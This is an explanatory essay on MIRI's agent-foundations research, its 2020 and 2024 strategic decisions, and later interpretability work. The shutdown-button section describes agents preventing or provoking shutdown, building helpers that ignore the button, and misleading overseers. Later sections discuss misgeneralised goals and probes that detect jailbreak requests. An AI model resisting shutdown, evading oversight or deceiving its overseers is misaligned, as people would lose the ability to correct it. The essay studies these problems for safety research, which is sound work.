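Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical fact, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

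*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Each day a slow process publishes some theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. The traders are computer programs whose daily running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

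A trader's success depends on the value of its holdings in different "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. The published theorems rule out some worlds by the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let *T*ᵢ now stand for the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and let *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) be the value of the trader's total holdings in world *W*. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day *n* and every world still possible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

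Suppose the price of an unproved conjecture keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader can buy one share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat. The trader never risks more than 40 cents, and its profit grows without limit. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore eventually settle.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose a theorem says that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither sentence has a proof. Their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If those prices lasted, a trader could make this profit repeatedly.

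The definition must also handle sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

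Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact to find prices. It combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices each day so that the supertrader has no profitable trade. They prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor.

The criterion implies that the prices approach a logically consistent set of probabilities over unlimited time. It also implies that a logical inductor can, long before that limit, learn patterns it has no time to check. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far longer than the one before. After some point, the inductor gives a high probability by day *n* to the claim that run *n* will print one of those numbers, even if the run would take centuries. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being a 7.

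The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it. They show that ten others follow, which is strong evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

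However, the criterion allows any finite amount of bad reasoning. A trader that makes a million dollars from the market's early mistakes and nothing afterwards does not count as exploiting the market, because its profit has an upper limit. The guarantees therefore give little information about how well an inductor will perform by a particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses computing resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how fast it learns.

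It is also not a decision theory, because it assigns probabilities to sentences but does not choose which sentences are worth thinking about or which action to take. To decide what to do, an agent would still need a way to evaluate the actions it will not take.

The result usefully changed the question of successor trust by showing that a logical inductor learns to trust its own future beliefs. If it learns that next year it will give a sentence a probability above 90 per cent, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent now. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is approximate and does not require a proof. But the result covers only the same algorithm at a later date. An agent that builds a different and more capable successor also needs to know how the successor will act on its beliefs.

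### The shutdown button

A corrigible system lets people correct it. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and two co-authors, studies a small part of the problem of building one: how to give an agent preferences under which it shuts down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press.

Simple designs fail because the agent compares the value of finishing its task with the value of shutting down. Suppose finishing the task is normally worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent will stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is worth 20, the agent will try to get them to press it. Setting both values at 10 works only until the agent finds a way to earn 12 from the task.

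Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's reward automatically. If the button is pressed, the agent receives enough extra reward to bring its total up to what it expected without a press, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one.

The agent also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. If checking the wiring lowers its score by a tenth of a point, it will not check. For the same reason, it may build a helper that ignores the button. The extra points can also offset damage caused by an interruption, so a plan that would leave a furnace burning after a shutdown scores as well as one that would not.

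Utility indifference therefore solves the narrow problem of incentives to press or protect the button, but not the problem of building a system that stays correctable. Soares and Fallenstein call it a partial solution and acknowledge that a formal definition of corrigibility "remains elusive". They also reject penalties for deception, because an agent could look for ways to mislead people that the formal definition of deception doesn't cover. They want the agent to reason in a way that gives it no incentive to deceive.

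### Agents that are part of the world

A real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand. It cannot store a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include itself. Other agents may also be able to predict what it will do or contain copies of it. Most theories of rational choice instead treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, receives information from the screen and acts through the controls.

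In 2018 the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reorganised the agenda around this difference in *Embedded Agency*. They kept most of the earlier problems and added subsystem alignment, the problem of preventing the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

In one of MIRI's examples, Löb's theorem can lead an agent to take a $5 note when it could have taken a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof of what it would get in each case, then takes the better option. Consider the claim "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If the agent found a proof of this claim, it would take the $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, which would make the second half of the claim true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. So if the claim has a proof, it is true. The agent's theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the claim itself.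 An agent that acts on the first such proof it finds may take the $5, and nothing it observes will contradict its reasoning.

A related problem arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the agent compares its options by changing its own choice while holding the copy's fixed, it will choose betrayal, even though the only possible results are that both cooperate or both betray. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should replace this method when the other player is an imperfect copy that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

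*Embedded Agency* gave these problems a common explanation but did not solve them. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, published in 2020, are a more precise attempt at one part. MIRI (2020) describes them as an intended successor to the usual model, in which an agent and its environment exist from the start and exchange information through fixed channels.

A Cartesian frame has a set *A* of things the agent could do, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a function from *A* × *E* to *W*, the set of possible worlds. It amounts to a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. For example, an agent might control a window:

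| Agent's option | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the window | Shut, rain | Shut, dry |
| Open the window | Open, rain | Open, dry |
| Shut it only if it rains | Shut, rain | Open, dry |
| Open it only if it rains | Open, rain | Shut, dry |

An agent with all four options can, in effect, observe the rain, because it can make its choice depend on the weather, while an agent with only the first two cannot. People can therefore tell from the table what an agent can observe, without assuming it has a separate input such as a camera. They can also divide the same situation into agent and environment in different ways and compare the resulting tables.

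MIRI reports that the work focused on using this approach to define subagents and the order of events in time. It gave exact definitions to ideas that had been informal, but it does not show how to find the right table for a physical system or which options such a system has. A frame also requires every option to be possible in every environment. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, some combinations of option and environment cannot occur, so someone must first find a better way to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment.

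### Would the theory apply to machine learning?

When MIRI published its agenda, a reader of the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

Machine learning makes this objection stronger. Developers train a network rather than writing down its axioms, preferences and decision rules, and whatever reasoning it does emerges in its weights. Löb's theorem limits agents that act only on a formal proof, but a trained network may never use such proofs. Even a perfect theory of rational agents might therefore give developers nothing to check or change in the network.

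Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early work might be irrelevant, but thought failing to prepare was a much larger risk. They argued that without a theory, people would have to rely on intuition to judge whether a system's shortcuts were safe. They also expected the problems they studied to arise for almost any sufficiently advanced system, however it was built.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda with eight research areas on learning systems. MIRI planned to split its time about equally between this agenda and the original one. It described working on several of these approaches at once as a hedge in case some of the problems proved unsolvable.

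The reply is a good argument for doing some theory early, but a weaker one for the claim that no alignment plan can be reliable without this particular theory. Shannon's analysis helped chess programmers because they wrote programs that searched through possible moves. Even AlphaZero used a search procedure that its developers wrote. For MIRI's theory to help in the same way, someone would have to build its concepts into a network or recognise them in one after training.

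All four topics depended on this link to real systems, so without it none of them would help. Logical induction, the programme's clearest success, could not show whether the link existed, because it is a result about an ideal market, not about anything a network learns.

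## MIRI's two verdicts, 2020 and 2024

In 2017 MIRI began a largely unpublished search for a way to build AI that people could understand and align, without relying on gradient descent. In December 2020 its leaders announced that this research had "largely failed". In June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team because the same leaders doubted that the team's work would produce results in time.

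The 2020 announcement was about MIRI's other programme, though people sometimes take it to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. MIRI (2017) had said it would explore new directions while continuing its agent-foundations agenda, and the 2020 announcement listed Garrabrant's Cartesian frames among the year's most interesting public work. When someone misread the announcement in a forum post, a MIRI employee replied that MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations.

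| | 2017 research directions | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A transparent basis for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent | A mathematical account of how a reasoner inside the world should believe, decide and trust |
| Technical results | Almost entirely unpublished | Many published |
| Verdict | December 2020 | June 2024 |
| Stated reason | Too little hope, partly because progress was too slow | Significant results unlikely in time |
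| What happened to the staff | Some left, some changed projects, some tried to rescue the work | The team left to work independently |

The mistake is easy to make because "agent foundations" has both a broad and a narrow sense, and the two programmes had much in common. MIRI's leaders expected that people who weren't excited by logical induction wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

### What MIRI began in 2017

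The fullest public description comes from Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, written when he was MIRI's executive director. The programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. It had three main themes:

- New low-level foundations for optimisation, meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start.
- Parts of cognition that people could follow as cognition, without a return to the hand-written symbols and rules of early AI.
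- Experiments on alignment problems deeper than those that researchers had previously studied in software.

Soares was not trying to beat existing machine learning on speed or efficiency, and warned that the new methods would not sort pictures of cats anytime soon. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes his share of the unpublished research only as a mixture of mathematics and implementation. One question Soares hoped the work would help answer was whether anyone could limit, without loopholes, how much optimisation takes place inside an optimiser.

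The purpose was what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares gives the example of infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that students can now learn. MIRI thought that ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI system at a goal were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

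This had been the purpose of agent foundations too, but the new programme was easier to staff. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual type of mathematician, but could now use good engineers from many backgrounds. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019, it had added eight, with a ninth due to start, and had doubled its research team (MIRI, 2019).

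In 2018 nobody involved expected the research to die out soon, and some hoped it would lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. Soares also reported that, while working mainly on the new directions, he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting one's successors. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

He admitted that progress was hard to show. For the time being, he wrote, people would have to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. This is a serious handicap for a research team, because its members can feel steadily less confused for years without getting any closer to a system they can build. The builders of an image classifier, by contrast, find out the same day if it doesn't work.

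### Keeping the results private

In 2018 MIRI also announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It did this partly because it feared that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI.

Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large the rounding errors might be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and publishing it does no harm. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat on its own, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its discoveries would resemble.

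Another reason was that some researchers were avoiding whole areas of thought because they had not yet worked out whether an idea there would be safe to share. Researchers reported that they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped outsiders very little. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which were much less useful to other physicists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

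He expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, collaborate and raise money. But he also expected it to speed up the research overall.

The policy's effect on donations is the best documented of these drawbacks. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the campaign raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, and that several donors said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to judge MIRI's work. The review lists other possible causes, including the price of cryptocurrency, changes in US tax law and the chance absence of any gift above $100,000, but does not estimate how much each mattered. The shortfall was only about 5 per cent of MIRI's spending the following year. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

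The loss of outside criticism may have mattered more. Abram Demski of the Agent Foundations team wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this lack of feedback slows research significantly, contrary to what some people at MIRI believed. He added that there was always an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if MIRI discovered something good enough, but it was never clear to him what that would be.

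Soares and Demski were both giving impressions, and nobody has measured the effect of secrecy. It quite possibly helped people to have ideas but made it harder for them to find out which ideas were bad. The second effect would have been especially damaging for a programme with so few demonstrations.

### The verdict of 2020

In December 2019 MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in a MIRI strategy update that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He was uncertain whether it had failed because of "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain", or "flaws in the underlying theory".

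He did not choose between these explanations, which have very different implications for other researchers. If the team carried out a good idea badly, another team should consider trying it again. If the domain is just very hard, the idea may still work for people with more time. If the theory is wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt, and researchers elsewhere should check whether they rely on the same theory.

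The update gives slow progress as part of the reason for losing hope. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, because someone may build very capable AI before anyone knows how to align it. If a project is moving slowly enough, its researchers should drop it and look for one that could succeed in time. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) similarly cited less concrete progress than expected.

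MIRI's main stated reason for its 2020 verdict was that the work was too slow for the deadline. MIRI did not claim to have proved anything impossible or identify a particular obstacle, whereas Barnes and Christiano described one that same month when they explained why they were leaving debate. If poor execution was the real cause, the project failed without properly testing its idea. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought the projects might be rescued.

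The argument from the deadline also depends on the researchers having a better use for their time. MIRI had not found one, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from outside MIRI. They chose to search for a new plan instead of repairing the old one. That was sensible if they were more likely to find a new plan than to fix the old one, but they published no estimate of either probability.

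In 2018 MIRI believed it could efficiently turn engineers' work into research progress. It then doubled its team, but progress was still too slow. This is some evidence against that belief, though many of the new staff had been there for less than two years.

The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together. They found that they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the most important questions, and changed course more often. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes.

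### From new research plans to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better. It considered housing a range of approaches, or committing to a single new one if it found one with a real chance of working. Meanwhile, it supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 directions on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Agent foundations therefore did not become MIRI's main focus again when the programme that had replaced it ended.

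No technical plan convinced MIRI's leaders. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he did not "see a way out through hard work alone". MIRI's staff turned to debating other alignment researchers and writing about why they themselves were pessimistic.

MIRI then turned towards politics for two reasons. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made the deadline seem closer. The public and policymakers also took warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In October 2023, MIRI (2023) announced a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and said that technical research was no longer its top priority.

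In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, communication with a broad audience, and research. It expected to prioritise the first two. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

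In the update, MIRI said it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team, and gave no sign that the Agent Foundations team would soon leave. In another footnote, however, it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

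### The verdict of 2024

In its newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced rapidly, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

MIRI's senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has its own funding. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, but the newsletter does not explain why.

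This decision is easier to classify than the one in 2020, because the only reason MIRI gave was the deadline. In the newsletter, MIRI did not suggest that the theory was flawed or the problems insoluble, and it praised the team for "some stellar work". It did not cite a shortage of money either. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

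Before the team closed, taking part in the decision process took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. Applying for grants and jobs then took up more. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding. He set up a page where supporters could pay him directly. He planned to carry on with roughly the same research because people inside and outside MIRI had told him he should.

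### Was the deadline a good enough reason?

MIRI's forecasts give some idea of how strong the time argument is. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, because one researcher said 52.

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and an even chance of arriving within nine years. Research that needs five more years would then finish first with probability

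(1/2)^(5/9) ≈ 0.68,

and research that needs twenty years would finish first with probability

(1/2)^(20/9) ≈ 0.21.

Under these assumptions, the deadline cuts the chance of finishing a twenty-year programme in time to about a fifth. The programme could still be worth continuing, depending on how likely the research was to succeed given enough time and on what else the same people and money could be used for.

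Some commenters accepted MIRI's judgement. One argued that MIRI had plenty of money and long experience of funding this work, so its decision to stop was evidence that the work was not worth funding. That is a reasonable inference about the research MIRI knew best, but the commenter exaggerated in saying that MIRI had stopped funding all safety research. MIRI was still supporting some at the end of 2024.

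One commenter agreed that the work MIRI had funded would probably not yield many useful results, but denied that this was true of every theory of agency. The commenter's examples included natural abstractions (the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts) and singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models learn). As far as the commenter knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had not been following most of them. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion between several researchers, also uses "agent foundations" to mean something broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work.

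This objection is convincing if the 2024 verdict is about how promising particular ideas are, because MIRI had tested only its own. It is weaker against the time argument, which applies to any theory that will take decades. Supporters of another theory would have to show that it could be useful sooner, for example because it already makes predictions about trained networks.

A commenter on MIRI's January update questioned the forecast of slow progress, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them had similar assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they assumed that something had to be at absolute rest. Einstein's theory of relativity then removed the need for the ether. The commenter thought a comparable change in assumptions could solve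 alignment within ten years.

The example shows that one slow decade does not guarantee another. But it is a poor guide to how often such breakthroughs happen, since people remember Einstein and forget the fields where nobody like him appeared. It is a better argument for funding several people with different assumptions than for keeping any one team together.

The most awkward objection for MIRI came from people who took its new policy seriously. MIRI was now campaigning for governments to halt AI development, and a halt is worth having only if somebody uses the extra time. One commenter asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it thought people had to solve eventually. In the calculation above, a ten-year halt would raise a twenty-year programme's chance of finishing first from 21 to 46 per cent if the theorists kept working during the halt.

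A MIRI employee replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the work existed. The footnote about human intelligence suggests another reason. If Soares and Yudkowsky expected smarter people to solve alignment, they would not think a halt made the present team's work much more valuable. The commenter had anticipated this answer and pointed out that those smarter people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

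The critics have the better argument, at least about sponsorship. Leaders who don't believe in a project have good reason to stop directing it, but sponsoring a project that had its own funding would have demanded much less of MIRI. There was also a case for a clean break, because an independent organisation could set its own agenda and raise its own money instead of depending on people who expected it to fail. It might also attract donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics. One person drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team.

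Another MIRI employee later described the team's work as a "slam dunk", because it had produced a great deal of good research and its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is compatible with the 2024 verdict, in which MIRI's leaders judged only whether work of this kind would help prevent a disaster in time. Logical induction is a success as mathematics whether or not anyone uses it to align an AI system.

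### What the two programmes cost

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the highest figure in 2020 and the lowest in 2022. The five-year total was between $29 million and $36 million. These figures cover the whole organisation, including administration and, later, communications. The 2020 figure also includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI has not published a separate figure for either programme.

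MIRI lost people as a result of both decisions. In 2020, some people who had worked on the 2017 directions left because MIRI's new plans no longer suited their skills. In 2024, it lost the whole Agent Foundations team, including people who had worked together for years on problems that few others understood.

The failure of the 2017 directions also taught outsiders very little, because MIRI has not published a technical account of what it tried. The post on obfuscated arguments ended the OpenAI team's work on debate too, but it described the obstacle clearly enough that theorists elsewhere could turn it into a precise problem and partly solve it. Nobody can do the same for the 2017 directions, and a group that wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent may spend years repeating MIRI's work without knowing which approaches it tried or what problems it encountered.

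MIRI kept the research secret because it thought its insights might help people build dangerous AI. That may be a reason to withhold the parts that worked, especially while some staff still hoped to rescue the project, but it is a weaker reason to withhold any account of the failure. Even a few pages on what the team had expected to build by 2020, and how far it got, could have helped others judge which of Soares's three explanations was most likely.

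### Where the researchers and ideas went

The former team did not regroup at a single organisation. Supporters set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but at first received relatively little. Several of the researchers continued to look for funding separately.

Demski kept working on the problem of trusting one's successors, which he calls tiling. In 2024 he gave two reasons for studying it: to find out when AI systems would want to preserve properties that matter for safety, and when people could justifiably trust those systems. *Seeking collaborators* adds the question of when an AI system would choose not to interfere with human decisions, which links tiling to older work on corrigibility.

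In spring 2025 he led a project with four less experienced researchers, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update*. Two of them became co-authors of his paper "Understanding Trust". He also recorded most of the meetings so that he could publish videos explaining the research, but admitted he had proven bad at that part.

In *Condensation*, Demski explains a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. The theory starts from the difference between storing information compactly and storing it so that people can use it. In one example, clerks at an information desk answer questions by fetching notebooks. Answers about fluid mechanics and about animal populations both rely on the same 30 pages on differential equations, and each also needs 20 pages of its own. If the desk keeps one 50-page notebook for each subject, the clerk has to fetch 100 pages for a visitor who asks about both. If the shared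 material has its own notebook, the clerk fetches only 70 pages for that visitor, and still 50 for a visitor who asks about one subject.

The best way to divide up the notebooks treats "differential equations" as a concept, because that concept is useful for several questions. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient ways of organising the same information use approximately matching concepts. Two people who have each organised their knowledge well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, by another writer, compares the theory with research on natural abstractions, one of the lines of work that critics said MIRI's verdict did not cover.

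About six months after the team left MIRI, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four co-authors published *Factored space models* (2024), a paper on cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. It cites Garrabrant's earlier work on inferring the order of events.

In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, for thirty participants at a château in Bohemia. Its mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. In 2020 MIRI had praised Kosoy's work on reasoning when all of one's hypotheses may be false. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers told participants not to attempt anything they could make significant headway on within a month. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to focus less on visible results. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but this is very little evidence of whether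 such research will succeed. The organisers planned another seminar as early as the end of 2026, and a longer fellowship.

They also quote Demski as saying that a recent language model, Claude 4.8, had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, so that he could just keep making progress. If AI models can speed up this kind of mathematics, the advances that brought MIRI's deadline closer may also reduce the time the research needs. The organisers are cautious about this because they expect models to be much better at solving well-defined problems than at working out what the right problems are, and they think agent foundations researchers are still mostly doing the latter.

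Abram Demski is a research scientist at AFFINE, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. If his main line of research goes well, it should eventually produce advice for engineers who build language models. He has also begun "guessing ahead" at what that advice might be, to find experiments people could run on current models without waiting for the theory.

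## When to test the doubtful part: rival rules and a case tested late

In 2022, two years before MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, Soares argued that almost nobody in alignment was working on the problem he expected to matter most, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond what it was trained on, while its good behaviour will not. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproducing, and humans went on to invent birth control. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each would help with this problem.

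In the post before it, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares had written that working out how to aim a very capable system at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. By this standard, most plans assume that the central problem is already solved. Someone who proposes to train AI systems to be truthful still needs a way to keep a very capable system directed at one goal, and Soares thinks nobody can do that even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

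He had two objections to ELK. First, a model might gain abilities from something other than gradient descent, as people gain most of theirs from culture rather than genes, and training might then be too slow to correct it. Second, the model's concepts might become too strange for the reporter to translate. A reporter that could translate them would itself be a very capable system, and someone would have to keep it honest.

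Soares also thought easier work gives false comfort. Training a language model to answer moral questions is about as easy as training it to explain jokes, so people who call this alignment may conclude that alignment is easy. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" and compared the field to pandemic planners who spend most of their effort getting people to eat healthily.

This advice is mainly about how a field should divide its effort, whereas the ordering rule from operations research is about how one team should order the parts of one plan. Soares said he would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas aimed at the hard problem, even if he doubted each of them. Having more independent agendas does make a success more likely. If each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent with ten agendas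 and 87 per cent with a hundred.

His advice is harder to apply to a single plan, because he does not expect people to get much more warning evidence than they already have. If nobody can observe a sharp left turn before it happens, a team cannot test early whether its plan would survive one, and can only argue about whether it would.

### Replies from the people he criticised

Soares wrote most of his criticisms as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of them. Several of those researchers replied in the comments.

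Christiano agreed that researchers should look for the hardest difficulties, but only among those they can describe concretely enough to say how a particular approach would fail. He thought that Soares's sense of the hard part had had little contact with experiments or formal reasoning, and was probably too imprecise to guide research. ARC routinely wrote down specific ways a model's abilities might generalise, such as longer chains of valid deduction or continued trial and error after release, and asked whether a proposed solution would generalise with them. Christiano found real problems this way, but none that ruled out ARC's approach.

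John Wentworth disagreed with Christiano. Soares had praised Wentworth's work on natural abstractions for attacking the real problem. Wentworth argued that making a vague difficulty precise is often the hard part, so people who work only on concrete difficulties may never reach it. He also argued that similar obstacles recurring in different plans are evidence of a common cause, even before anyone can define it. Christiano replied that he would accept this if the idea of the sharp left turn had come from a series of failed plans, but the plans he knew of failed for more basic reasons.

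Christiano's answer is convincing about the sharp left turn, because an argument that relies on a pattern needs examples of it. But Wentworth's general point fits ARC's experience. ARC spent years trying to define what counts as an explanation before it could properly test whether anyone could find one.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought a sharp left turn unlikely, and said he was trying to solve alignment in the situations he did expect. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right. He also expected that some useful ideas were ones nobody had thought of yet, and acknowledged that this made his position sound unfalsifiable. On both views, Soares may have picked the wrong problem as the hardest.

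The clearest argument for starting with easier work came from Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman, whose replies Soares quoted in the post. They were training image classifiers to detect when their training labels fit more than one concept. In one dataset, every smiling face had a matching word written on it, so the label could refer to either the face or the word. When the classifier was then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, it would ask a person what to do.

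Soares considered this a useful small tool that had little to do with aiming a very capable system. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, worried that calling such classifiers "aligned" would create a false sense of progress. Armstrong replied that he had worked on the problem for many years and that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for now. He thought practical experiments were now the way to find new theory and had already improved his understanding. Gorman added that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study today.

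Another commenter preferred a precise plan that was certain to fail over a vague one, because parts of the precise plan might be reusable. This is a good reason to do easier work, but a team could use it to continue indefinitely, since almost any experiment teaches something. A team that starts with the easier parts also needs to decide what result would make it stop.

### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

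One team at Google DeepMind did set itself such a test, after a lot of work on a method called the sparse autoencoder. A neural network represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each list *x* as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, whose entries are called latents. It then rebuilds the list from those latents, giving *x̂*. A typical version learns by minimising

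‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt list and λ sets how strongly training favours using few latents. Researchers hoped that each latent would match one concept the network uses. Because the method needs no labels, it might also reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

The most ambitious version of this hope was a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, calls this plan "enumerative safety". It works only if the autoencoder finds all the important concepts, each latent closely matches its concept, and people recognise the dangerous ones.

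Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers could not directly check whether an autoencoder's latents matched them. They could measure how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few latents it used, and much of the research tried to improve the balance between the two.

### A comparison with a simpler method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned in 2025 that if sparse autoencoders were ever to serve ambitious purposes, they should already help with some ordinary task. As the task, the team chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google language model. Some requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

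The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team compared it with sparse probes, which could use only one or a few latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of request, because it learns directly from labels. But they thought a sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

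The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test examples had new jailbreaks and new ways of making an alarming request harmless, such as asking the model only to repeat the request in capitals. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Method | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
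|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe, though sometimes close |
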